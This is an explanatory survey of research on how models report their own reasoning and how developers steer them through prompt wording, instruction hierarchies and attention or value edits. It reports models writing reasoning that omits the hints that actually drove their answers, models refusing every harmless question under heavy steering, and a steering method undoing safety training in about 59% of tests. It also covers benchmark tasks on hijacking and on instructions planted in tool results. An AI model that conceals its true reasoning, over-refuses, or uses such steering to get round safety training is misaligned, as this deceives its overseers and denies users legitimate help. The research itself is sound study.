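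There is also serious evidence that models can report what influenced their answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a model explained itself better than other models could, even when the others were more capable. This held for both the effects of removing parts of the input and the model's internal computations. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied models that had learned to give certain weights to the attributes of the options in a decision, as someone choosing a flat might weigh rent against size. The models could report these weights accurately, further training made the reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of decision. The weights came from training, so they would have been hard to guess from the prompt.

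*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps a separate model predict that behaviour, which is closer to everyday use. A model's own explanations consistently helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the study that don't reason before answering, had an advantage too.

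Such an advantage can have causes other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, so one can predict itself better than the other can merely because the other works differently. The results of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fit this objection, since models more similar to the target explained it better, and the target is most similar to itself. But comparing a weak model with a strong one, such as Llama with Qwen, can hide a real advantage.

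The positive results may also depend on the kind of question. When Zeng and colleagues put their own questions to two models from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, both had a skill of about −0.38. So models may well have some privileged access under some conditions, but there is no general advantage that a developer could rely on. Even if a model were proven to explain itself better than others do, its explanations could still be wrong most of the time.

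### Hints missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning carries influence from the prompt to the answer, and it also serves as an unrequested self-report of what influenced the answer. Researchers test the report by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If adding the hint changes the answer to B, the hint had influence, and an accurate report should mention it.

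A model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match what influenced it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, in which models based their answers on superficial cues in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that justified them on other grounds. Yanda Chen and colleagues studied newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Zeng and colleagues cite as an inspiration for their own planted hints.

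Whether a model mentions a hint seems to depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This makes it hard to interpret reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose that half of all answers depend on a hint, that these rates hold for those answers, and that the reasoning never mentions a hint the answer didn't depend on. If the reasoning doesn't mention a harmful hint, the chance that the answer depended on it falls from 50% to about 5%. For a helpful hint, it only falls to about 49%.

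The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "no" again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. In this study, models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

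Good results with hints may not carry over to other influences either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. Their own training did carry over to hints. Both of their models became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training data contained no hints of this kind.

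### Edits that the model writes itself

A model can also explain an answer by describing what would have changed it. For the kettle refusal, it might write, "If the delivery had been 3 days ago, I would have said yes." Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is valid if the edit changes the answer, and minimal if no smaller edit would do so. The change to 3 days is probably valid, but it doesn't show the developer whether the model's limit is 7, 14 or 30 days. A change to 30 days would show the limit.

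According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models can produce edits with one of these properties but not both. When free to choose, they make large edits that are trivially valid. When they have to keep the edit small, it often doesn't change the answer, as "35 days ago" wouldn't here. The paper attributes part of the problem to the models not trying to predict their own answer to the edited text, but explicitly asking them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

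This also limits what the highest scores in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark show. The three open models wrote edits that changed their answer in about half of all cases (0.49 to 0.57). The prompt asked for minimal edits, but the score counted only whether the answer changed. A model can therefore succeed by turning a question about a first exhibition into one about the second, as GPT-OSS-20B did during training, without revealing why it gave its original answer.

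### Using a self-report as a hypothesis

A self-report can still be a good source of ideas about what to test, though how much it helps varies. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a judge model rated whether answers had the right length, and a second model revised the judge's instructions using either the judge's account of how it decides or examples of the judge's errors. With an untrained GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the final error was larger using the account (0.81) than using the examples (0.43). With a version trained on self-modeling, the error was much smaller using the account (0.61) than using the examples (2.80). These are single runs, and the researchers describe the benefits across their wider tests as small and dependent on the setting.

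The form of the question matters too. Asking "Why did you refuse?" invites a plausible story, but one ablation can confirm or refute the answer to "Would you still refuse if the policy allowed 60 days?" Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models to write open explanations. These helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do but misled stronger ones, because they made specific, confident and often wrong claims about edits. A stronger model that has read the conversation may answer the same question just as well, so it makes sense to ask it too.

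Asking the model saves the most work when the prompt is long. If a prompt contains 500 passages, a developer could ask the model to name the five that mattered most and remove only those, one at a time. At 100 samples per removal, plus 100 for the complete prompt, this takes 600 answers instead of the 50,100 needed to test every passage. If removing a passage changes the answer, the developer has found a cause, regardless of how the model came to name it. If none of the removals changes the answer, the other 495 passages are still untested, and some of the five may state the same fact, in which case the developer would have to remove them together to see its effect.

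## Changing answers through the wording of the prompt

Once developers know which part of a prompt matters, they often change it. The kettle shop might want its assistant to apply the returns policy more strictly, or to stop giving in to customers who insist on a refund. Researchers call such deliberate changes steering. The simplest way to steer is to rewrite the text, which works with any model, including those that return only an answer. The effects vary widely. In recent experiments, adding one sentence moved a model's answers by 70 percentage points, while rewording a task description barely changed the overall score.

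### Opinions and instructions in the user's message

A customer who writes "I believe I'm owed a refund" states an opinion, while one who writes "Give me reasons why I'm owed a refund" gives an instruction. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how opinions and instructions affect a model's answer. The study used 20 statements of belief, in contradictory pairs, on ten topics ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Half of the 160 prompts asked the model to focus on evidence that supports or challenges the user's view, and the other half stated only the opinion. Every prompt ended with a yes-or-no question, and six models answered each one ten times.

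The design gives a model that ignores the wording a score of 50%. If it always answers that gravity makes objects fall, it follows the request to support that view and goes against the request to challenge it. Subtracting the share of answers that went against the prompt from the share that went along with it shows how far the wording moved the answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Followed the instruction | Shift | Agreed with the opinion | Shift |
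|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 70 | 50% | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81% | 63 | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75% | 50 | 57% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 45 | 47% | −6 |
| Apertus 70B | 68% | 35 | 51% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 19 | 52% | 3 |

Explicit instructions had a much larger effect than opinions in every model. They even changed answers about settled facts: 63% of answers followed the instruction on the DNA question, and 75% did on the triangle question. To justify a "no" on the triangle question, some models brought up spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. Giving the models more room to reason made almost no difference.

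Adas and colleagues use the word "manipulability" for both effects, but a model that argues against a fact on request may simply be treating the prompt as a debating exercise. The opinion-only prompts are a better test of whether a model drifts towards what its user believes. There the effect was statistically significant only for Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-5 Nano. (The paper's discussion names Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Qwen, but the p-value for Claude in its results is 0.211.)

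Gemini agreed with the user in 50% of its answers, but the test counts the 8% that took no side as not agreeing. Of the answers that took a side, 54% agreed with the user, a small effect that would pass the same test. On the French Revolution, only 43% of all answers agreed with the user. Ten topics are too few to show how any of these models would respond to opinions in general.

### Pressure, flattery and favours

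People also try to influence a model with the tone of a request. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, started from eleven tactics that organizational psychologists use to describe how people influence colleagues. They dropped four that didn't suit a single request to a model, such as offering to help with the work, and wrote eight openings for the other seven, including two for pressure. In one pressure opening, the user said they would be watching and warned of very negative consequences. In openings for other tactics, the user praised the model's skill or offered credit in exchange for a solution. The researchers compared these openings with a single neutral sentence asking for a solution.

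Five open-weight models, four of them Llama models or based on Llama, wrote about 180,000 programs for 1,055 short programming problems and 485 real bug reports. On the short problems, both pressure openings led to fewer correct programs and more security warnings than the neutral sentence did. No tactic produced significantly more correct programs than simply asking.

The differences were small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of at most 0.25 for correctness and 0.30 for security warnings. If half of all programs are correct, a d of 0.25 corresponds to a difference of about 12 percentage points. On the bug reports, the choice of tactic had no significant effect on correctness or security, though pressure led to longer code.

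The neutral prompt has 8 words and the first pressure prompt has 55, so length might explain some of the difference. However, a 69-word inspirational appeal did not significantly reduce correctness, and the 45-word offer of credit led to significantly fewer security warnings than pressure did. The content of the threats therefore probably matters, at least for security.

Individual examples are much weaker evidence than these averages. Deaconu and colleagues print two programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same problem, which is to cut dictionary words out of a string and leave as few characters as possible. They present the program written after the neutral prompt as correct and the one written after the pressure prompt as incorrect. But as printed, the neutral-prompt program is also wrong. For the string "abcd" and the words "cd" and "abc", it returns 2 instead of 1, while the pressure-prompt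 program returns the correct answer.

### When the system message and the user disagree

A developer who wants an instruction to take priority usually puts it in the system message. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested whether this works, using pairs of constraints that a model can't satisfy together, such as writing the entire response in English and writing it in French. According to Laddha and colleagues, the test combined 100 tasks with six such pairs, put each constraint in the system message once and in the user's message once, and ran the 1,200 prompts on six models. Even in these simple conflicts, separating system and user messages did not reliably make the models prioritize the system message.

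Tests of conflicting instructions need to try each instruction in both the system message and the user message, because models follow some constraints more often than others wherever they appear. Suppose a model answers in English 95% of the time when the system message asks for English and the user asks for French, and 90% of the time when the requests are swapped. The model follows the system message 95% of the time in the first case but only 10% of the time in the second. Swapping the requests lowers the share of English answers by just 5 percentage points, so nearly all of the apparent obedience to the system message in the first case comes from a tendency to answer in English.

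Social cues, such as attributing an instruction to a senior expert or saying that most people agree with it, can outweigh the rule that system messages come first. *Who is In Charge?* (Siqi Zeng, 2025) summarizes earlier results in which models often ignored this rule but strongly followed cues of authority or consensus. Zeng's own analysis of the internal computation found that the model registered conflicts between system and user more strongly than social conflicts, but resolved only the social ones consistently. This may be because ordinary text contains many examples of people deferring to experts and majorities, whereas models learn about system messages only in later training.

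*IHEval* (2025) covers more kinds of conflict, with nine tasks that a program can score. It compares prompts whose instructions agree with prompts whose instructions conflict, across system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Performance dropped sharply when the instructions conflicted. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that writing the order of priority into the prompt helped little in the IHEval tests.

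*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions about format, wording and style, and found large differences between the models. Some tended to follow the system message, others the user, and for a third group it made no difference which message contained the instruction. The system message had more influence in larger models of the Gemma 4 family, while the older Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The study covered only constraints that are easy to check, so it remains open whether conflicts over meaning or safety would turn out the same way.

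In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Laddha and colleagues tested 37 model variants on 2,336 scenarios and found that models that reliably put the system message above the user were not necessarily robust to conflicting text in tool outputs. They also note that IHEval's tool tasks use prewritten tool calls, so the model never chooses a tool itself.

Real applications may need more than three or four levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the usual scheme is wrong to treat all messages of one type as equal, because a company's own database deserves more trust than an unknown website, yet both arrive as tool results. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to twelve levels, and the best of 13 models scored only 42.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that moving an instruction to the system message will make it override conflicting ones, and should test it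 in both places on the model the application will use.

### Rewording the task description

Many prompt guides recommend describing the context, phrasing the task carefully and giving the model a role. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these parts matter for classifying texts. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 had to recognize gratitude, "meaning making" (something positive that came out of a bad experience) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world). The researchers treated human labels as the correct answers.

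For each task they assembled 50 prompts, drawing at random a version of the context sentence, the task description and the definition, plus any number of detailed rules. One of the options for the context was to leave it out. They scored the prompts by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the human-labelled cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's finds that the human labels confirm:

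F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With GPT-5.4, the choice of context or task wording changed the average F1 by at most 0.01 for gratitude and 0.02 for the other two tasks. Leaving out the context sentence never lowered F1 by more than 0.02. But on new texts, the best complete prompt for negative core beliefs scored 0.83 and the worst scored 0.55.

Most parts had opposite effects on recall and precision, which explains much of the difference. For example, asking GPT-5.4 whether a text contained "strong evidence" of a negative core belief lowered recall by 0.12 and raised precision by 0.10, so F1 fell by only 0.02. Only three of the 71 parts tested raised both measures, by 0.01 each.

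Several such shifts in the same direction lower F1 much more than one does. If precision and recall both start at 0.7, a shift of 0.1 from recall to precision lowers F1 from 0.70 to 0.69, but three such shifts lower it to 0.57. The worst prompt for negative core beliefs combined a narrow definition with three strict rules, each associated with a drop in recall of 0.09 to 0.13. The best prompt contained two of the same rules, but balanced them with rules that let the model accept more kinds of evidence.

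Kim and colleagues measure the difference between how often a model gives a certain label under a framed prompt and under a neutral one. An overall score can hide this difference. For example, a prompt that tells the model to look for contradictions might raise the share of "contradiction" labels from 30% to 40% while accuracy stays the same. Someone estimating how common contradictions are would get a different result from each prompt.

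Adding a persona, such as clinical psychologist or expert annotator, to the best prompts changed F1 by at most 0.01 for both models on all three tasks. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.05, so changes this small could be due to chance. The results do make a large benefit from personas unlikely, at least for this kind of classification.

### What examples and instructions contribute

Examples had a larger effect than personas. Anglin and colleagues tried 50 random sets of 4 to 10 labelled texts with each prompt and kept the best set. This raised the score of the weakest prompt for negative core beliefs from 0.55 to 0.81 with GPT-5.4, but added only 0.03 on average to prompts that were already good. Many of the sets lowered the score, so adding examples without testing them is risky.

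*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) measured how ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters performed on ten datasets when different parts of the prompt were corrupted. The four models used to illustrate the effect scored below 5% when given only the question, and adding four worked examples raised their scores by 25 to 35 points. Without examples, a model that didn't know the permitted labels could hardly score at all, since most tasks required an exact label.

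Giving the examples wrong labels lowered most models' scores by no more than 6 points, though Llama 2 70B's fell by 18.6. Replacing the labels with random words lowered the scores of nine of the ten models to below 8%. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing which words could serve as answers, and much less by showing which answer went with which text. False examples can still do harm, as the arithmetic experiment with false sums showed.

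The researchers also replaced the instructions with random words of the same total length:

| Model | Examples only | Examples and random words | Examples and real instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama 7B | 40.8 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 33B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 |

For GPT2-xl, real instructions added 12.6 points, but random words added 12.3, so the meaning of the instructions had almost no effect. For Llama 2 70B, random words slightly lowered the score, while real instructions raised it by 15.4 points. Without the random-word comparison, an experimenter would have attributed similar gains in both models to the content of the instructions.

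In experiments by Shivagunde and colleagues, scores fell sharply when a short instruction followed the test question but none of the examples. Llama 2 70B dropped from 64.5 to 35.1. They conclude that repeated text helps by itself. But the same model scored 55.9 when the instruction was left out everywhere, so the large drop seems to come mainly from the mismatch between the examples and the test question.

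### Automatic prompt search

Because it is hard to guess which wording will work, developers can let a program search for one. Anglin and colleagues used a loop based on a method from 2022:

1. Start with an existing prompt.
2. Ask the model to write five variations that keep the output format.
3. Run each variation on labelled training texts and calculate its F1.
4. Keep the best one and use it as the starting point for the next round.

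They ran five rounds, which makes 25 new prompts per search, and kept the prompt with the highest score from any round. With roughly 250 training texts, each search takes more than 6,000 classifications. The following scores come from other texts, which the search had not used:

| Task and model | From the weakest prompt | From the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, GPT-5.4 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.90 |
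| Gratitude, Llama 3.3 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.87 |
| Meaning making, GPT-5.4 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Meaning making, Llama 3.3 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Negative core beliefs, Llama 3.3 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.74 |

The search usually improved a weak prompt, although only the gain from 0.76 to 0.85 was statistically significant. It never made a weak prompt as good as the best of the 50 prompts that the researchers had assembled from their own definitions and rules. When the search started from that prompt, it helped little or made it worse, and the highest training score often came in the first or second round. So longer searches would probably not have gained much.

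Choosing the prompt with the highest score also favors lucky prompts. Suppose that 25 prompts are equally good and that each measured F1 has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The winner will then appear about 0.06 better than it is. The bias is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when all the prompts run on the same texts, because they share part of the error. A developer who checks the test set after every revision and keeps what works is running the same search by hand and using the test set as training data.

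Anglin and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their texts into three parts. They used the first to choose prompts, the second to compare techniques and the third only for the final result. The F1 of the chosen combinations fell between the second part and the third, from 0.93 to 0.92 for gratitude, from 0.90 to 0.85 for meaning making and from 0.91 to 0.85 for negative core beliefs.

The researchers consider random variation between samples a bigger problem than overfitting, because the gap between their best and worst prompts didn't shrink on new texts. The final scores are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.76 to 0.92 for the last two tasks. But each winner had the highest of 36 scores on the second part, so some decline was to be expected even if the prompts were sound.

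### Telling a real effect from a lucky prompt

As with ablation, a fair test of an added sentence needs a control edit of about the same length in the same place. The kettle shop might add "Follow the returns policy exactly, even if the customer argues" and compare it with "The shop has sold kettles in this town since 1987", also ten words long. If correct refusals rise from 60 to 75 in 100 with the first sentence and to 72 with the second, we can attribute only 3 of the 15 points to the instruction.

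The comparison also needs items that weren't used to choose the wording. Running both prompts on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because only items where the prompts differ provide evidence about which is better. Suppose that on 200 new customer messages, the new prompt corrects 30 wrong decisions and makes 15 right ones wrong. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 6 corrected and 3 made wrong, the ratio is the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

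Testing the same change in wording on a second model shows whether its effect is general or specific to one model. In Anglin and colleagues' tests on negative core beliefs, adding written reasoning to the weakest prompt with examples lowered F1 from 0.81 to 0.45 with GPT-5.4 but raised it from 0.69 to 0.76 with Llama 3.3. The weakest prompt and its examples differed between the two models, so differences between the models may not explain the whole contrast. A developer whose application uses only GPT-5.4 can mostly ignore the Llama result, but should repeat the test whenever the application moves to a new model.

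## Changing how much weight the model gives to a part

Rewording a prompt still leaves the model to determine how much weight each part gets. Developers who run an open model themselves can change this weight directly, without changing the text. They usually do this in the attention heads. A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight, and developers can edit either the weights or the vectors.

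Suppose in one head, the position about to produce the first word of the answer gives 0.1 of its attention to the system message, 0.6 to the user's request and 0.3 to the rest of the prompt. Multiplying the system message's weight by 5 gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1.4. Attention weights have to add up to one, so the software divides all three by 1.4 and gets 0.36, 0.43 and 0.21. The system message now has about three and a half times its old share, and the other two shares have each fallen by 29%.

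The same edit is possible one step earlier. A head first computes a score for every position and then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of a position = e^score / sum of e^score over all positions

Adding ln 5, or 1.61, to the scores of the system message multiplies their exponentials by 5, so this also produces 0.36, 0.43 and 0.21.

### Boosting attention to marked text

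Three methods use this arithmetic. PASTA comes from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, SpotLight from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, and InstABoost from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. In all three, someone marks the text that deserves more attention. If that text is the system message in the example, the weights become:

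| Method | Heads | Edit | System | User | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| PASTA | Selected | Multiply all unmarked text by 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | All | None, because the share is already 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | All | Multiply marked text by 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| InstABoost, factor 5 | All | Multiply marked text by 5 | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.214 |

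PASTA's edit is drastic, so the choice of heads matters. Zhang and colleagues steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked high on all four. For LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this search requires generating about 4 million answers, but it is done only once per model. Steering 50 to 100 heads worked best, and steering every head worked less well.

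LLaMA-7B averaged 67 over the four tasks with the plain prompt, 73 with three worked examples and 95 with PASTA. With PASTA, the average was 86 when the researchers chose the attention heads without using the task they were testing. Marking the important text in the plain prompt lowered the average to 49 with asterisks and 42 with quotation marks.

The other model in the study, GPT-J, was told to give a person's occupation in JSON, a data format. PASTA raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25% to 19%. Both models are also old and were not trained to follow instructions. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests on seven newer models, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction changed by between −3 and +3 percentage points with PASTA.

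SpotLight intervenes only where the marked text receives less than a target share of attention. It multiplies the text's weight by the target divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the share is 0.02 and the target is 0.1, the factor is 5 and the new share is 0.1/1.08 = 0.093. The rescaling always leaves the share slightly below the target. With a target of 0.1, SpotLight added 5 to 11 points to the share of prompts on which the same seven models followed every instruction. It also improved question answering when the researchers marked the paragraphs that contain the answer, but a user would rarely know which ones those are.

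Too much emphasis can make a model apply an instruction where it doesn't belong. In one test, the system message told the models to refuse harmful requests and answer all others. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. SpotLight avoided this at a target of 0.1, but the models answered notably fewer harmless questions as the target rose. SpotLight also uses more time and memory. On one benchmark, it increased Llama 3.1 8B's time per answer from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds.

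InstABoost adds the same constant to the scores of the marked text in every head and layer. Guardieiro and colleagues justify this with an idealized model in which attention picks out the rules that apply at each step. If m of them come from the instruction and k from the rest of the prompt, a boost by a factor M makes the instruction harder to override by a factor of:

(m × M + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and M = 5, the competing text needs to be (5 + 3)/4 = 2 times as strong to win. The same model predicts that too large a boost suppresses details the answer needs. The researchers compared the methods on Llama-3-8B, tuning the strength of SpotLight and InstABoost on separate examples. The table gives success rates in percent:

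| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking on an AI persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Getting past safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost is the only one of the three that never does clearly worse than the plain instruction. Its most striking result, on safety training, is hard to interpret because a random vector added to the model's hidden states (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) succeeded 82.5% of the time on those tasks. Refusals may be easy to disrupt, in which case success is weak evidence that the model was obeying the boosted instruction.

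SpotLight makes answers less relevant at high settings. Guardieiro and colleagues instructed a model to be sad and asked it how it defines art. At a target of 0.2 it gave a sad definition, and at 0.4 it talked only about its own sadness. When methods that add vectors to the hidden states fail, they tend to produce repetitive or garbled text instead. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) points out that these methods also need vectors computed in advance, which limits them to traits someone has already defined.

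SpotLight performed best in its developers' tests and InstABoost in most of its developers' tests, but the tasks differed, so it isn't clear which is better in general. An effect that grows with the boost can still be ambiguous without the right control. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), a driving model's planned path shifted more as the boost to another vehicle grew, usually towards that vehicle's side. But the shift was about a tenth the size of the random variation between runs, and the study had not yet tested equal boosts elsewhere in the image. The boost also never reached the part of the system that writes the model's reasoning, so the unchanged reasoning isn't evidence of robustness.

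### Scaling the value vectors instead

V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026), leaves the attention weights alone and edits the value vectors. It relies on direct logit attribution, a way of splitting up the score of the next token. At each position the model keeps a running list of numbers, to which every head and layer adds its output. At the end it compares the list with a fixed direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's logit. Because the list is a sum, the logit is (apart from a normalization step that the method ignores) also a sum, and each stretch of the prompt has a share in it through each head:

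contribution of a span = sum over its positions of attention weight × effect of the value vector on the token's logit

Suppose the system message asks for English and the user asks for French, and the most probable first token is "Je". In invented numbers:

| Head | System message's contribution to "Je" | User's contribution to "Je" | V-Steer edits this head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
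| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |

The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Mark the span that should win the conflict and the span that should lose.
2. Run the model over the prompt once. Software normally stores the value vectors from this pass anyway, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.
3. Find the most probable first token and calculate both spans' direct contributions to it in every head.
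4. Select the heads in which the lower-ranked span contributes more.
5. In those heads, multiply the stored value vectors of the higher-ranked span by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranked span by 0.25 (the default factors).
6. Write the answer using the edited store.

Applied to the earlier numbers, the difference from attention steering looks like this:

| Edit | System | User | Rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
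| None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Attention to system × 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Values of system × 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| V-Steer's default factors | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Scaling the values happens after the softmax, so the effective weights don't have to add up to one. The rest of the prompt, which may contain the document the user is asking about, keeps its weight of 0.30 instead of dropping to 0.21.

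This advantage is smaller than it looks. The third row is exactly 1.4 times the second, so the head passes on the same mixture in both cases, but in the third it counts for more relative to everything else the model adds up. That seems to make some difference in practice, since attention steering with comparable tuning reached 58% to 79% on the conflicts described below, less than V-Steer in every setting.

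V-Steer's clearer benefit is speed. It edits the store once, while attention steering has to intervene at every new token and can't use the fastest attention software. On Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.3 without steering and 24.7 with attention steering.

### How well V-Steer works

The main test used the conflicts between system and user messages from Control Illusion. As a comparison, the researchers added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint." to the system message. These are the shares of answers that followed the system message when the conflict was part of a task:

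| Model | Instructions | No steering | Added sentence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detailed | 7.3% | 18.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Simple | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Detailed | 8.8% | 8.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Simple | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Detailed | 4.3% | 25.3% | 83.5% |

Across both ways of framing the prompts, compliance rose from 4–18% to 70–92%, while the added sentence raised it only to 9–32%. A preference for certain constraints can't explain this, because the benchmark tests each constraint in each of the two messages. The added sentence barely changed which heads favoured the user's text, which may be why it helped so little.

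IHEval has more realistic conflicts, and there the gains were uneven. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

| Task | Instructions agree | Conflict | Conflict, V-Steer | V-Steer and written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules, one turn | 71.1 | 14.5 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Classification | 96.9 | 0.1 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting a hijacking attempt | 66.2 | 19.2 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Withholding information | 64.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
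| Instruction planted in a tool result | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 55.6 | 11.3 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

The written reminder of the order of priority did little by itself (an average of 14.4) but helped considerably when combined with V-Steer, especially in classification. In the tests with planted instructions, this model scored zero even when the instructions agreed, so its zeros there aren't a fair test of steering. There is therefore no evidence that V-Steer works where a tool-using agent would need it most.

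V-Steer with the reminder beat HieraCRO, a method that retrains the model, on three of four models, but by less than 2 points each time. Training was still clearly better on safety tasks, where one retrained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.5, compared with 54.2 for V-Steer with the reminder.

V-Steer also lowered the average score by 2 points when the system message and the user agreed, and scores on the two safety tasks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. To measure the effect on general ability, the researchers used a cruder version that boosts the entire system message and suppresses the entire user message. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell from 66.1 to 57.6, which isn't surprising, since the suppressed user message contained the question. Reducing the suppression from 75% to 25% raised the score to 64.2, and compliance in one Control Illusion setting was still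 60.6%, up from 6.8%.

### What the method needs and what it overlooks

V-Steer needs access to the stored value vectors, so customers who can only send text to a hosted model can't use it. It also needs the conflicting spans to be marked, which another language model can do nearly as well as an exact text search if given one worked example. An automatic version that groups heads by where they attend did much worse, with 29% to 58% compliance on Control Illusion. Marking whole messages is simple and often works, but on IHEval's task-execution category it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 38.1 to 15.4.

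The selection of heads depends entirely on the answer's first token. This makes sense when the conflict is between English and French, because the first word shows which instruction the model is following. But if the system message asks for at least 300 words and the user asks for fewer than 50, the answer might begin with "The" either way, so a head's contribution to that token doesn't measure its effect on length. Direct logit attribution also leaves out a head's indirect effects through later layers.

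Neither gap made much difference on Control Illusion. Selecting heads by gradients, which include indirect effects, performed about the same. Editing only the heads that V-Steer had rejected gave 5% to 16% compliance, so the selected heads are the ones that matter. Yet editing every head scored 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than V-Steer in all four settings tested. The selection did reduce breakdowns into repetitive text, from 0.29% of answers to 0.02%. In these tests, then, V-Steer's high compliance came mostly from scaling the right spans, and choosing among heads contributed very little.

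V-Steer's selection may also exclude few value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the model's heads share each set of value vectors, and V-Steer edits the set if any of the four favours the wrong span. If each head had an independent 50% chance of favouring the wrong span, V-Steer would edit about 94% of the sets.

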